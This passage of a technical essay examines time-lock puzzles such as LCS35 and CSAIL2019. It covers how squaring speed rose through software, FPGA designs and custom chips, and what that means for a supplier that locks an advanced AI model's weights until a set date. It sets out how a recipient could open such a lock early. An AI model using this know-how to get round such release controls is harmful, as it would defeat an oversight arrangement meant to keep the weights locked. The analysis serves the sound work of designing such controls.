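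That Pentium ran at 800 MHz, whereas the original estimate was for 500 MHz. Fabrot adjusted for this and got about 3,600 squarings per second, although scaling in proportion to clock speed gives about 3,900. He also said that someone at the security company RSA had originally estimated 3,300, and that Rivest then picked 3,000. So on a 500 MHz machine, even good software would have been at most about 30% faster than Rivest's figure. Fabrot concluded that the 1999 estimate was quite good and that the error was in the assumed growth in computer speed.

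If GMP was eight times as fast as Java and managed fewer than 4,000 squarings per second, a Java program should have managed fewer than 500, not 3,000. Either the gap between them was much smaller in 1999, or the 3,000 figure didn't come from a Java program. Fabrot also wondered about the gap and planned to test it. The discrepancy hardly matters for the forecast, because 3,000 was close to what the best software of the time could do.

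A Java test would have been much more misleading in 2015. At an eighth to a tenth of Fabrot's speed, a Java program would have done 76,000 to 95,000 squarings per second and needed 27 to 33 years. That speed is only a little above Rivest's forecast for 2016, so the tester would have concluded that the puzzle was nearly on schedule, while the same computer with free software could have solved it in 3.3 years. A supplier that wants to know how fast its puzzle can be solved therefore has to test the best available software.

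### Faster squaring at a lower clock speed

Rivest was too optimistic about clock speeds. Processors never reached the 10 GHz he expected for 2012, and Fabrot's ran at just under 4 GHz. That was about eight times the 500 MHz in the original estimate, while the forecast implied a factor of 20 by 2016. If only clock speed had improved, Fabrot's computer would have done about 24,000 squarings per second, and the puzzle would have taken him more than a century.

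But the number of cycles per squaring fell by a larger factor than the clock speed rose. A 500 MHz processor doing 3,000 squarings per second spends about 167,000 cycles on each one. Fabrot estimated that his processor needed about 5,150, or one thirty-second as many. Rivest's forecast was therefore about 2.5 times too high on clock speed but left out a 32-fold gain in work per cycle, and dividing 32 by 2.5 gives the overall error of about 13.

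Granlund's tests show roughly where the gain came from:

- With a recent version of GMP, the old Pentium finished the test in 2,391 seconds instead of 6,460. Better software alone had therefore made the same chip 2.7 times as fast.
- Fabrot received a result for a more recent Intel processor as well, of the same generation as his own. With current software it took 46 seconds, so replacing the hardware gave another factor of 52.

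These times are for the slower of the test's two variants. The faster variant gives similar factors, 2.8 for software and 63 for hardware.

In another message to Fabrot, Granlund attributed a factor of about five in the hardware speedup to clock speed and a factor of three to four to the change from 32-bit to 64-bit multiplication. A 32-bit processor has to split a 2,048-bit number into 64 pieces, which means 2,080 small multiplications per squaring, as in the FPGA design with 64 words. A 64-bit processor needs only 32 pieces and 528 multiplications, about a quarter as many. Clock speed and word size leave a further factor of roughly three to four. Fabrot attributed part of this to newer processors taking fewer cycles for some instructions.

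The contributions of software and hardware can't be completely separated. Granlund said his team had done little for the old 32-bit processors in the previous ten years, so the Pentium result leaves out any improvements they wrote for newer chips. Software's true contribution is probably larger than 2.7.

None of these changes required a breakthrough in squaring. Rivest had used the industry's forecast of chip speed to predict squaring speed, but the two speeds diverged. This mistake is easy to repeat because manufacturers publish clock speeds and road maps, but nobody publishes forecasts of how long a 2,048-bit squaring will take.

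### The jump to special hardware

Cryptophage's FPGA was 20 times as fast as Fabrot's computer. Peffers told The Register that it was about ten times as fast as software. Fabrot's program was not the fastest possible, which explains part of the difference. In Granlund's best test on a processor like Fabrot's, a squaring took 0.9 microseconds, and at that speed the whole puzzle would take 2.3 years. The FPGA was about 14 times as fast as Granlund's best test.

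In 1996, Rivest and colleagues assumed that intelligence agencies' hardware was only slightly ahead of consumers'. The LCS35 runs measure a related gap, between a home computer and a chip that anyone could buy. Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* reports that similar FPGA cards cost about $5,000 and that Amazon's cloud service rented them for less than $3 an hour. At that price, renting one for 61 days would cost less than $4,400. A government that orders its own chips could presumably do better.

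Rivest said afterwards that he had not anticipated breakthroughs like FPGAs, which in 1999 were less sophisticated and less widely available. They would have been difficult to include in a forecast built on annual growth, because processor speeds rise over many years and the puzzle's creator can follow the trend, while the gain from special hardware comes as soon as somebody finishes a design. Encryption chips had long multiplied numbers of this size, but research on verifiable delay functions gave engineers a new reason to make each squaring in a single long chain as fast as possible.

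Once such a chip is available, the solver's earlier progress also saves little time. With Cryptophage's FPGA, a solver starting from scratch would have opened LCS35 in 61 days. A solver that had followed Rivest's schedule since 1999 would still have had about 78% of the squarings left in April 2019, and finishing them on the FPGA would have taken 47 days, two weeks less than starting from scratch.

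### Twenty years of waiting, about three of work

Rivest said in his 2019 talk that the attempt to make a 35-year puzzle had come "within a factor of two". In calendar time this is correct, since the puzzle lasted 20 years and 35 divided by 20 is 1.75. But for most of those years, nobody is known to have been working on a run that succeeded. Rivest had no idea that anyone was trying. According to ScienceBlogs, which spoke with Fabrot, YuL's comment was the only substantial thing Fabrot had found about solving the puzzle before he announced his solution. When Fabrot contacted MIT, the laboratory named in the instructions no longer existed, and he says the director of its successor had never heard of the puzzle.

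So the date of the solution depended on when someone became interested as well as on how fast computers were. If Fabrot had never seen the puzzle, Cryptophage would have solved it first, less than four weeks later. Without either of them, the third team would probably have solved it soon afterwards, since it was three quarters of the way through. But if all three had started a few years later, the puzzle would have stayed closed longer, and the forecast would have seemed better even though it was no more accurate.

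A fairer test is when a solver who began in April 1999 could have finished. Suppose the speed of good software rose steadily by about 38% a year, from 3,600 squarings per second at that time to Fabrot's 758,000 at the end of 2015. A solver who always had the latest computer would then have finished in early 2016, after about 17 years. Real progress was less smooth, so the date could be off by some years in either direction. But the estimate suggests that Rivest's "factor of two" is about right even for a solver who started at once.

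A forecast can be wrong by a factor of 13 about speed but only a factor of two about the date, because early machines are slow compared with later ones. Even a solver far ahead of the forecast gets through only a small part of the chain in the early years. A solver exactly 13 times as fast as Rivest's forecast in every year from 1999 would have needed almost 14 years, not 35/13 = 2.7. At twice the forecast speed, it would have needed 27 years.

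This protection disappears for a solver who starts late with a fast machine, because the solving time then falls in proportion to the machine's speed. At the forecast speed for 2016, a computer without upgrades would have taken 42 years to do the whole chain, but Fabrot took 3.3 years. At the forecast speed for 2019, such a computer would have taken 34 years, but Cryptophage took two months.

Outside accounts usually judge the forecast by the solving time. Abadi, Ristea and colleagues (2023) call LCS35 "a poignant example" of how hard it is to predict solving speed, because a puzzle intended to take 35 years took 3.5 on an ordinary processor and two months on FPGAs. Jane Street describes the estimate as "off by a factor of ten". The comparison is uneven, because the 35 years assume a new computer every year from 1999, while Fabrot used one computer from 2015. The ratio of solving times is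 close to the true speed error only because a computer running at the speed forecast for 2016 or 2019 would happen to take 42 or 34 years, not far from 35.

Rivest was more critical of the forecast in other comments than "within a factor of two" suggests. He readily admitted that he had overestimated the puzzle's difficulty. In MIT CSAIL's announcement he said that nobody had found a way round the roughly 80 trillion squarings, but that the resources needed for each one had fallen "by much more than I predicted". A supplier of locked weights therefore needs to distinguish the number of squarings from the resources each one takes. Both solvers had to do every squaring, as intended, but LCS35 opened early because each one came to need far fewer resources.

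For a supplier, the speed errors are a better guide than the calendar error. Missing the date by 15 years looks tolerable for a birthday puzzle, and LCS35 stayed secret for some of those 20 years only because people weren't trying to open it. A recipient that has been promised the weights of an advanced AI model will have been trying since the handover, or will at least be watching for a faster chip.

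Assuming a higher growth rate would not have been safe either. If Rivest had foreseen growth of 38% a year and applied it to all 35 years, he would have set *t* about 250 times as high. Fabrot's processor would have needed about 800 years for that many squarings, and Cryptophage's FPGA about 41. The rapid growth had also slowed by 2019, at least at Intel, where, according to Granlund, several successive generations of processors had essentially the same core under new names. Unless someone built a much faster chip, a recipient would still have been squaring long after 2034.

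## Faster squaring on programmable chips

The FPGA that solved LCS35 was about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's processor. Engineers have since made such designs faster and published several of them, so a recipient of locked weights could build on them.

### Where the time goes in one squaring

Multiplying takes less time than adding up the products or reducing the sum by the modulus, which in the fastest designs is also mostly addition. The FPGA that Amazon rents out consists of three connected pieces of silicon, called dies, each with 2,280 small ready-made multipliers. Together they can compute all 2,080 word products of a 1,024-bit squaring at once. Signals also need time to cross the chip. Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019) includes an estimate by one contestant, Andreas Brokalakis, that signals in his design spent about twice as long on the wires as in the logic.

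The products line up in columns, as in long multiplication on paper. In a squaring of 64 words, the tallest column holds about 64 numbers. If the chip added them two at a time, it would have to wait for the carries after every addition. A compressor circuit avoids the wait by turning three numbers into two with the same sum, handling each column independently. Take 5, 3 and 7, which are 101, 011 and 111 in binary. The units column contains three ones, so the circuit writes 1 and carries 1. The twos and fours columns contain two ones each, so it writes 0 and carries 1 in both. The written digits make 001, or 1, and the carries make 1110, or 14. The sum is still 15.

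Ten layers of these compressors reduce 64 numbers to two, and 128 numbers need only one more layer. An FPGA can use fewer layers because its logic consists of lookup tables, tiny memories that each hold one output bit for every combination of up to six input bits. Three lookup tables side by side can count the ones among six bits and output the total as a three-bit number. Five layers of these six-input compressors reduce 64 numbers to three, which the chip can add directly.

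### Carries that move only one word

That last addition still produces carries that can run the whole length of the number. Erdinç Öztürk designed the method that Cryptophage used to try to stop them. Earlier designers of such circuits had cared more about throughput than latency, he explains in *Modular Multiplication Algorithm Suitable For Low-Latency Circuit Implementations* (2019). According to Supranational's *About VDFs*, he originally developed the algorithm for custom chips, not FPGAs.

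His remedy is the spare bit in each word. A decimal example shows why it works. If 999 is stored in three boxes as 9, 9, 9, adding 1 brings the last box to 10. That box keeps the 0 and the 1 carries to the next box, which then also holds 10. Ordinary arithmetic would require another carry, but if each box has room for numbers slightly above 9, the 10 can stay where it is. The boxes then hold 9, 10, 0, which still represents 900 + 100 + 0 = 1,000. Every box carries just once, all at the same time, so this step takes no longer for a long number than for a short one.

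One spare bit per 16-bit word is enough to hold the carry from the neighbouring word. The sum of 128 numbers of 16 bits each has at most 23 bits. The lower 16 bits stay in the word, and the upper seven, worth at most 127, are added to the next word. That word's own lower 16 bits are worth at most 65,535, so its total is at most 65,662, which is below the 17-bit maximum of 131,071.

The disadvantage is that the same number can now take several forms. The boxes 9, 10, 0 and 10, 0, 0 both hold 1,000, and the chip cannot reliably compare two numbers until it has settled all the carries. Ordinary division compares numbers at every step, so a chip that uses spare bits needs another way to find remainders.

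### Remainders from a table

Öztürk's design looks up remainders in tables. In the 253 example, the chip found the remainder of 1,296 by adding the table entries for 1,024 and 256 to the 16 left over from the lower bits. The chip can save additions by looking up several bits together. The three bits worth 1,024, 512 and 256 have eight possible combinations, and a table can hold the remainder for each. For 1,296 these bits are 1, 0 and 1, and the entry is 15. Adding the leftover 16 gives 31, as before, with one lookup instead of two.

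Larger groups leave fewer numbers to add but need more memory. The square of a 1,024-bit number has about 1,024 bits above the modulus. Splitting these into groups of six requires 171 tables of 64 entries each, or about 1.4 megabytes. Groups of eight would need only 128 tables, but each would have 256 entries, for a total of about 4.2 megabytes. Six suits this FPGA well because its lookup tables have six inputs and are next to the adders, while the chip's larger memory blocks are slower to read.

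The sum of 171 remainders is usually larger than the modulus. The chip squares this slightly overlong number in the next round without correcting it, and works out the exact remainder only when someone wants to read the result.

The modulus determines what the tables contain but hardly affects the rest of the circuit. A recipient could therefore develop and test its machine before receiving the puzzle, then insert the real modulus. On an FPGA, this means loading new tables or, at worst, rebuilding the design. A rebuild took one contestant in Supranational's competition between eight and eleven hours.

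### Devlin's design

Devlin, an engineer at Jane Street, used Montgomery multiplication, an established method that removes digits from the right-hand end of a number instead of the left. To reduce 6,561 by 253, for example, the chip adds 3 × 253 to get 7,320, which ends in zero, and drops the zero to leave 732. It then adds 6 × 253 to get 2,250 and drops that zero to leave 225. Neither step requires a comparison or a table of remainders.

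The correct remainder is 236, not 225. Each dropped zero divided the number by ten, so the result is off by a factor of 100 in arithmetic mod 253 (225 × 100 leaves a remainder of 236). The method compensates by storing every number multiplied by 100. Squaring a stored number produces two factors of 100 and the reduction removes one, so the result is again in stored form. The solver has to convert numbers only at the beginning and end of the chain.

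Without tables, the chip has to do two more multiplications per squaring. The first finds which multiple of the modulus to add, and the second computes that multiple. A full 1,024-bit multiplication would take 4,225 of the FPGA's small multipliers, far more than one die has. Devlin needed only the lower half of the first product and the upper half of the second, so he could use the same multipliers for the squaring and then for each half-product. His design fits on one die and leaves eight multipliers unused.

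If the chip skips half of a product, a carry from the missing half might change the half it keeps. This can happen only if the words at the boundary are full of ones. The circuit checks for that pattern and computes the full product when it appears. The pattern is so rare that this hardly changes the average speed.

### The contest of 2019–2020

The two approaches competed in a contest run by the VDF Alliance, a group of individuals, companies, non-profits and universities that develops open hardware for blockchains. Blockchain designers, like the supplier of a time lock, worry that an outsider could do the squarings much faster than assumed, which would make their delay too short. They hoped to learn how large that danger was by paying for faster designs. The contest opened on 1 August 2019 with $100,000 in prize money (VDF Alliance, 2019).

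Supranational, the company from the Cryptophage team, ran the tests. Contestants used a 1,024-bit modulus and the FPGAs in Amazon's F1 cloud service, so everyone had the same hardware. Each design had to perform 2^30 squarings, a little over a billion, from a published starting number and then from a secret one. The baseline was Öztürk's design, which took 50 nanoseconds per squaring, and the winner would receive $3,000 for every nanosecond below that.

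Eric Pearson won the first round with 28.6 nanoseconds per squaring and received $64,200. The baseline design sent parts of each number through the same circuits in turn and took eight clock cycles per squaring. Pearson cut this to four by spreading the calculation over more of the chip. He also moved the remainder tables from the large memory blocks to the small lookup tables.

In the second round, the prize rose to $5,000 per nanosecond, and contestants could study all the first-round designs. Supranational's *FPGA Competition Round 2* describes a longer test of 2^33 squarings, or about four minutes. Pearson reached 25.2 nanoseconds per squaring. The first round had cut 21.4 nanoseconds from the baseline and the second cut only 3.4 more, which suggests that Öztürk's method was approaching its limit on this chip.

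Whether another method could do better is less clear. Every first-round entry was a variation on the baseline, and Jane Street says that nobody wanted to build something from scratch only to find it was slower. The Alliance therefore offered a separate $5,000 prize for the fastest FPGA design that didn't use Öztürk's algorithm. Devlin won it with a time of 46 nanoseconds, using Montgomery multiplication after judging several other methods a poor fit for an FPGA. His design beat the original baseline with a single die, so Montgomery multiplication can compete, but one contestant's first attempt is weak evidence of how fast it could become.

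| Design (1,024-bit modulus) | Clock speed | Clock cycles per squaring | Time per squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Öztürk baseline | 161 MHz | 8 | 50 ns |
| Pearson, first round | 140 MHz | 4 | 28.6 ns |
| Pearson, second round | 159 MHz | 4 | 25.2 ns |
| Silicon Tailor (crashed in testing) | about 33 MHz | 1 | 30 ns (target) |
| Devlin | 65 MHz | 3 | 46 ns |

Clock speed is a poor guide to latency here. The contestant called Silicon Tailor planned to do a whole squaring in one long cycle. Splitting the work into several shorter cycles would let a chip start a second calculation before it had finished the first, but in a single chain each squaring must wait for the previous one to finish, so the extra stages would only delay the signal.

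Eighteen teams signed up for the first round and five submitted designs, but Supranational found that only two teams' designs worked fully. Silicon Tailor's three designs, with targets between 29 and 30 nanoseconds, crashed the computer that hosted the FPGA. Brokalakis aimed for 24 nanoseconds, but his design reached only 40 and gave the wrong answer. Supranational blamed late starts and a lack of testing on the real hardware, and noted that the working designs came from professionals with hardware experience. A state can hire such people, so the need for experience would not hold it back. But a supplier should distinguish between a calculated speed and one that a machine has sustained with correct results.

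### Power

Pearson reported that his design drew up to 48 watts on Amazon's hardware. It needed special power management, including a gradual start over about a thousandth of a second. Devlin's smaller design needed none. In simulation, Devlin's design drew 4.9 watts and Pearson's drew 18.3. Since Pearson measured far more than that on the real chip, the simulated figures are better for comparing the designs than for predicting actual power use. By those figures, Devlin's design used about half as much energy per squaring, although each squaring took nearly twice as long.

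At 48 watts, a ten-year run would use about 4,200 kilowatt-hours, less than an average American home uses in six months. Renting the FPGA at the $1.65 an hour that Supranational quoted in 2019 would cost about $145,000 over the ten years. Either amount is trivial for a government. A recipient could easily afford several FPGAs, to check one run against another or to replace a broken card. The supplier could not detect the work from the recipient's power consumption, although it might detect a large data centre that way.

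### Longer numbers

A 1,024-bit result does not predict how a design would perform on LCS35 or other locks with a modulus as long as LCS35's. Doubling the length of the number doubles the number of words and roughly quadruples the number of products. The remainder tables also need four times as much memory, because there are twice as many and each entry is twice as long. For a design with 16-bit words and tables that take six bits at a time, the requirements are roughly as follows.

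| Modulus | Words | Products per squaring | Memory for remainder tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 64 | 2,080 | 1.4 MB |
| 2,048 bits | 128 | 8,256 | 5.6 MB |
| 3,072 bits | 192 | 18,528 | 12.6 MB |

The three dies of Amazon's FPGA have 6,840 multipliers in total. That is enough to compute all the products of a 1,024-bit squaring at once, but not those of a 2,048-bit squaring. A longer squaring needs several passes through the multipliers, and each pass adds time.

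Silicon Tailor showed how to square numbers with fewer multipliers. To square 23, for example, the method splits it into 2 and 3. The square is 100 × 2² + 10 × (2 × 2 × 3) + 3², and the middle product, 12, equals (2 + 3)² − 2² − 3². Three small squarings replace one large one, and the chip can split each of them again. This design used 940 multipliers for 1,024 bits. Doubling the length would triple that to about 2,800, which would fit on Amazon's chip. However, the extra additions and subtractions roughly double the number of logic levels a signal must pass through, so the method saves space but may not save time.

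In measurements, a longer modulus slows squaring less than the table might suggest. Öztürk's baseline took 50 nanoseconds per squaring at 1,024 bits, and Cryptophage's FPGA, using Öztürk's method, took 66 to 70 at 2,048 bits, which is 30 to 40% longer. This is largely because the number of addition layers grows slowly as the columns get taller. Devlin estimated that his own design, scaled up from one die to three, would solve LCS35 in a little over two months, or about 70 nanoseconds per squaring.

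If Pearson's 25.2 nanoseconds also grew by only a third, a 2,048-bit squaring would take about 33 nanoseconds, and LCS35 would open in a month. That is probably too optimistic, because Pearson's design already filled most of the chip at 1,024 bits and could not simply expand. For a 2,048-bit lock, an FPGA of that generation has reached 20 times Fabrot's speed and might reach 40 times.

Other FPGAs have different proportions of multipliers, memory and logic, so the best design varies from chip to chip. *Low-Latency Modular Exponentiation for FPGAs*, from a team at the chip maker Intel, presents nine designs for 1,024-bit numbers that use these resources in different proportions, so engineers can adapt them to the chip they have. The same team then worked on a much longer modulus.

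### CSAIL2019

CSAIL2019, which Rivest published in spring 2019, has a 3,072-bit modulus and a chain of 2^56 squarings, roughly 900 times as long as that of LCS35. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected solving time of at least 15 years, until 2034. Like LCS35, the puzzle comes with a time capsule. According to the instructions reproduced by ScienceBlogs, the laboratory's director will open the capsule in 2034 even if nobody has solved the puzzle by September 2033.

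Opening the puzzle in fifteen years would require completing each of its 2^56 squarings in about 6.6 nanoseconds. Pearson's second-round chip had a clock cycle of 6.3 nanoseconds and needed four cycles, or 25.2 nanoseconds, to square a number a third as long. No FPGA is known to have squared a 3,072-bit number that fast, and even at that speed the puzzle would take 57 years. At Cryptophage's 66 nanoseconds per squaring, it would take about 150 years.

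The 6.6 nanoseconds are an average over the whole period, so a solver could start more slowly and upgrade later. But even if the longer modulus did not slow squaring, a solver that began at Cryptophage's speed in 2019 would have had to become about 29% faster every year to finish in 15 years. Fabrot's computer, at its LCS35 speed, would need about 3,000 years.

Rivest's intermediate milestones let people follow progress on the puzzle. The Intel team of Gribok, Pasca and Langhammer published the first solutions to them. *CSAIL2019 Crypto-Puzzle Solver Architecture*, the 2023 version of their paper, describes a solver on a medium-sized FPGA from Intel's Agilex series. Such a chip has too few multipliers to compute all the products of a 3,072-bit squaring at once, so the team developed a method that spreads each modular multiplication over several clock cycles. Engineers can adapt the method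 to larger or smaller FPGAs. The circuit fills almost the whole chip, which makes it hard for the placement software to keep every connection short enough for the clock, so the team also had to find a new way of arranging the circuit.

By 2023, the solver had produced the first 21 of the 28 milestones, and the 2024 version of the paper raised this to 23. Each milestone is twice as far along the chain as the one before it, so the 21st, at 2^48 squarings, is only 0.4% of the way through, and the 23rd, at 2^50, is 1.6%. Nobody appears to have published a later one.

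The dates put an upper limit on the solver's average latency. Even a run that lasted from the puzzle's release to the end of 2024 would have done 2^50 squarings in less than six years, at under 160 nanoseconds each. The true figure is probably well below that. A two-year run, for example, would have averaged 56 nanoseconds per squaring.

The full chain is 64 times as long as the part up to 2^50. A machine that took two years to reach 2^50 would need 128 years for the whole puzzle. To finish in 15 years, a solver would have to reach 2^50 in under three months. At that rate, the next milestone would have taken only another three months.

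CSAIL2019 may therefore open too late, the opposite of what happened with LCS35. If FPGAs of this kind remained the fastest machines available, the puzzle would stay closed for decades after 2034, and a recipient promised a model's weights that year couldn't read them. A supplier can't rely on the puzzle staying closed that long, however, because these solvers are slowed by the FPGA's shortage of multipliers, and a state that orders a custom chip can include as many as the squaring needs.

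## Custom chips and the least time one squaring can take

The designer of a custom chip can place exactly the gates that squaring needs close together and connect them with plain wires, whereas an FPGA has a fixed layout and programmable switches.

In *SoK*, a talk on hardware for blockchains, Öztürk, Drake and colleagues compared the time for one 2,048-bit squaring on different kinds of hardware. A simple Python program took about 5,000 nanoseconds, GMP about 1,200, and hand-written machine code about 1,000. Graphics chips were a poor fit, partly because they run at lower clock speeds and data takes time to travel to them and back. Öztürk's FPGA design, which solved LCS35, took about 70 nanoseconds. The team expected a modern custom chip to take about 5, which would make it about 14 times as fast as the FPGA and 200 times as fast as the best program.

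The 5 nanoseconds is an estimate from design software, because nobody had made this chip. The software turns a description of the circuit into a list of gates, places the gates, draws the wires and adds up the delays along the slowest path. The estimate therefore includes wire delays, but finished chips can differ from it. Supranational's *Evaluator ASIC Design*, a draft specification for a chip of this kind, includes a circuit for lowering the clock speed because chips vary with manufacturing and operating conditions.

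Mert, Öztürk and Savaş (2020), in *Low-Latency ASIC Algorithms of Modular Squaring of Large Integers for VDF Evaluation*, looked for the fastest circuit they could design, with as much work as possible done in parallel. Earlier work had usually balanced speed against chip area. The paper proposes three algorithms, all of which leave spare room in each word for carries, as Öztürk's FPGA design does. One is a form of Montgomery multiplication, one looks up remainders in memory, and one reduces directly by a modulus known in advance. The delays and gate counts are estimates from gate-level circuits, not measurements on silicon.

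In all three algorithms, the depth of the circuit, which is the number of gates on the longest path a signal takes, grows with the logarithm of the modulus length. Each doubling of the modulus length therefore adds roughly the same small number of gates to that path. A supplier can choose a longer modulus to make factoring harder, but doing so will hardly slow a custom chip.

A recipient can't simply copy a good FPGA design onto a custom chip. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Flexible Different-Radix Montgomery Modular Multiplication for Hardware Implementation*, found that a six-input compressor is 20% faster on an FPGA than one made from ordinary three-input compressors. They advise against using it on a custom chip, where it needs much more complicated logic than two ordinary compressors in a row. This complexity doesn't slow the FPGA, because a lookup table takes equally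 long for any function of its six inputs.

### The chips that companies built

Ethereum and Filecoin, two blockchain projects, planned a chip that would have done almost exactly what the solver of a time lock needs. *Verifiable delay functions and attacks*, a discussion on Ethereum's research forum, describes it as a chip for squaring modulo one fixed 2,048-bit number. The slides *Ethereum 2.0 randomness using a Verifiable Delay Function (VDF)* give "rough expectations" of 2 nanoseconds per squaring, 7 watts and an area of 20 square millimetres on the 16-nanometre process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) Supranational's draft still listed the latency as "TODO – 2 ns?".

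According to CoinDesk's *There's a New Plan to Build the Hardware for Ethereum 2.0* (2018), Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation expected to spend $15 million to $25 million on research and development and another $5 million on 5,000 machines. That is a small budget for a government. Development costs nearly the same whether the factory makes five machines or 5,000, so a recipient that needs only a few would still pay most of the total.

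Filecoin's *Collaboration with the Ethereum Foundation on VDFs* (April 2019) announced joint work on the design, and the partners considered grants to study whether such chips were viable. By November 2021 they had turned to another kind of delay function. ZKProof's *Collaboration Introduction* (2021) presents a plan for one that works with SNARKs, which are short proofs that a calculation was done correctly. The project appears not to have produced a chip for RSA squaring, the kind used in time-lock puzzles.

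That doesn't show that the chip would have been hard to build. A blockchain needs a modulus whose primes nobody knows, because anyone who knew them could skip the delay. Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024) note in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* that generating such a modulus jointly has proved challenging and error-prone. The supplier of a time lock doesn't have this problem, because it is supposed to know the primes.

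Supranational did develop a chip for the replacement, a function called MinRoot. MinRoot repeatedly takes fifth roots modulo a prime of about 256 bits, and each root requires 254 squarings in a row. Biryukov and colleagues report, citing Supranational, that the chip uses a 12-nanometre process and computes each root in 257 clock cycles of 0.9 nanoseconds, or about one cycle per squaring. A participant in an earlier forum discussion, *Minimal VDF randomness beacon*, had come close to this figure, guessing that a 256-bit squaring would take about 1 nanosecond on a custom chip.

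Biryukov and colleagues also found a weakness in MinRoot itself, and the projects paused their plans for it. In *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues acknowledge that the Ethereum Foundation has struggled to build a working delay function.

Chia, another blockchain company, delivered its chips to customers. Chia's *We're Going to Ludicrous Speed* (2023) forecasts 800,000 to 1,000,000 steps per second for the chip, compared with about 260,000 for the fastest machines without it. The price was $1,000 per unit, and research and development had taken more than three and a half years. Chia (2024) reported that by June 2024 buyers around the world had received their units and many were using them.

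This is a gain of three to four times over an ordinary processor, far less than the estimated 200 times for RSA squaring. Chia's *Timelord Architecture* says that Chia's machines square in a "class group", where each element is a set of three related numbers instead of a single remainder. This difference probably explains the smaller gain. According to *Low-latency Hardware Architecture for VDF Evaluation in Class Groups*, by Zhu, Tian and colleagues, the machine starts each squaring by computing a greatest common divisor through a long series of reductions. It then shrinks the resulting numbers in a loop that runs about 200 times when the group's defining number has 2,048 bits. Each pass through the loop needs the result of the previous one, so extra circuits help less than they do with RSA squaring. Zhu and colleagues' circuit, which they tested only in design software for a 28-nanometre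 process, was 3.6 times as fast as a good processor.

Custom chips gain very little with class groups, but a supplier who used these groups for the lock would have to compute the whole chain of squarings itself before the handover, because nobody knows a practical trapdoor for them. Blockchain designers like class groups for the same lack of a known trapdoor.

Chia's three and a half years are the best public evidence of how long such a chip takes to develop. A state could be quicker, because RSA squaring is simpler and much of the design work is public. It could be slower if it had to train its own engineers or couldn't use a modern factory.

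### A modulus that arrives after the chip

The fastest way to reduce a square is to build the modulus into the wiring. For the toy modulus 253, the bit worth 256 contributes a remainder of 3 (binary 11), and the bit worth 1,024 contributes 12 (binary 1100). The chip can therefore connect the first bit directly to the columns worth 1 and 2, and the second to the columns worth 4 and 8, without a table. If the modulus were 247, the first bit would contribute 9 (binary 1001), and the same wires would be in the wrong places.

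The planned Ethereum chip would have had this limitation. Supranational describes a predefined modulus and lists memory addresses for the starting number, the number of squarings and the result, but none for a new modulus. Even if somebody had made 5,000 of these machines, none could have worked on a lock whose modulus the supplier chose later.

A recipient that wants its chip ready on the day of the handover needs one that can load a modulus. Such a chip could store the remainders in its own memory. With one remainder for each of the 2,048 upper bits, the table takes half a megabyte, and all four million bits have to be right next to the adders. The signal passes through only a few more gates than in the hard-wired version, but the chip is larger and its wires are longer.

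With Montgomery multiplication, the chip only has to load the modulus and one other constant, 512 bytes in total. But the method adds two multiplications, each of which has to wait for the one before, and this could lengthen the critical path by more than half.

If the lock lasts longer than chip development takes, the recipient can also order a hard-wired chip after the handover and run the chain on other machines until it arrives. By keeping the modulus secret until the handover, the supplier can delay the fastest kind of chip by a few years but can't prevent it.

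### A proven minimum

Wesolowski and Williams (2020) proved that any circuit that correctly squares every 2,048-bit number, modulo a number of that length, must have a depth of at least 12. They measure depth in two-input AND, OR, NAND and NOR gates. The limit applies to all designs, including future ones, however many gates they use.

Most of this number comes from a simple argument. After one gate, a signal can depend on two input bits, after two gates on four, and after eleven on 2,048. If even one bit of the result depends on every bit of the input, the circuit needs at least eleven gates in a row. Wesolowski and Williams raise this minimum to twelve, only one more than it takes to combine the bits, so it allows almost nothing for the arithmetic. They also show that a circuit needs a depth of at least nine even if it is right for only 76% of inputs and can use any kind of two-input gate.

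The theorem doesn't exactly cover the fastest designs. It applies to circuits that output the correct remainder, while Öztürk's method passes a slightly overlong number from one squaring to the next and computes the exact remainder only at the end. This probably changes little, because the overlong number still has to depend on all the input bits.

Real circuits are much deeper because adding is hard. A rough count for a hard-wired 2,048-bit design goes as follows.

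- One gate forms each product of two bits. With duplicates removed, the tallest column contains about 1,024 bits.
- Sixteen layers of three-input compressors reduce these columns to two numbers. A signal can pass through four of the theorem's gates in each compressor, so this takes up to 64 gates.
- The 2,048 upper bits then each add a remainder. About half the bits of these remainders are zeros, which need no adders, so the columns are again about 1,024 bits tall and take another 64 gates.

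The total is about 130 gates in a row, which is more than ten times the proven minimum and does not include the carries between the two additions. For a 4,096-bit modulus, each addition would need two more layers of compressors, which would raise the total only to about 146.

The same count gives about 90 gates for a 256-bit number. Supranational's MinRoot chip squares a number of that length in 0.9 nanoseconds, or about 10 picoseconds per gate (a picosecond is a thousandth of a nanosecond). This average includes the delay in the wires, and it is approximate because the chip's actual circuit may be deeper or shallower. At that speed, the theorem's twelve gates would take 0.12 nanoseconds, and the rough design's 130 gates would take 1.3 nanoseconds. Ethereum's goal of 2 nanoseconds would leave 0.7 nanoseconds for carries and longer wires, which seems ambitious but not absurd.

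The theorem also ignores the time it takes to copy a signal. In a squaring circuit, each input bit is used in about 2,000 products, but a gate can drive only a few others quickly. If each amplifier feeds four more, the signal must pass through six in a row to reach every product.

The theorem also assumes that wires add no delay. Light in a vacuum would take 15 picoseconds to cross a square chip with an area of 20 square millimetres, which is about 4.5 millimetres wide. That is longer than the average gate takes, and signals in thin metal wires are much slower. In every squaring, some signals have to travel most of that distance, because the highest bits of a number affect the lowest bits of the next remainder. Adding circuits to save a few gate delays also makes the chip bigger and the wires longer, so the theoretical minimum cannot be reached in practice.

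### Several squarings at once

Wesolowski and Williams's limit applies to a single squaring, so a machine that could jump several squarings ahead might average less time per squaring. Bernstein (2020) criticised a paper for overlooking known algorithms that use more hardware to shorten this kind of chain of squarings, but he gave no figures.

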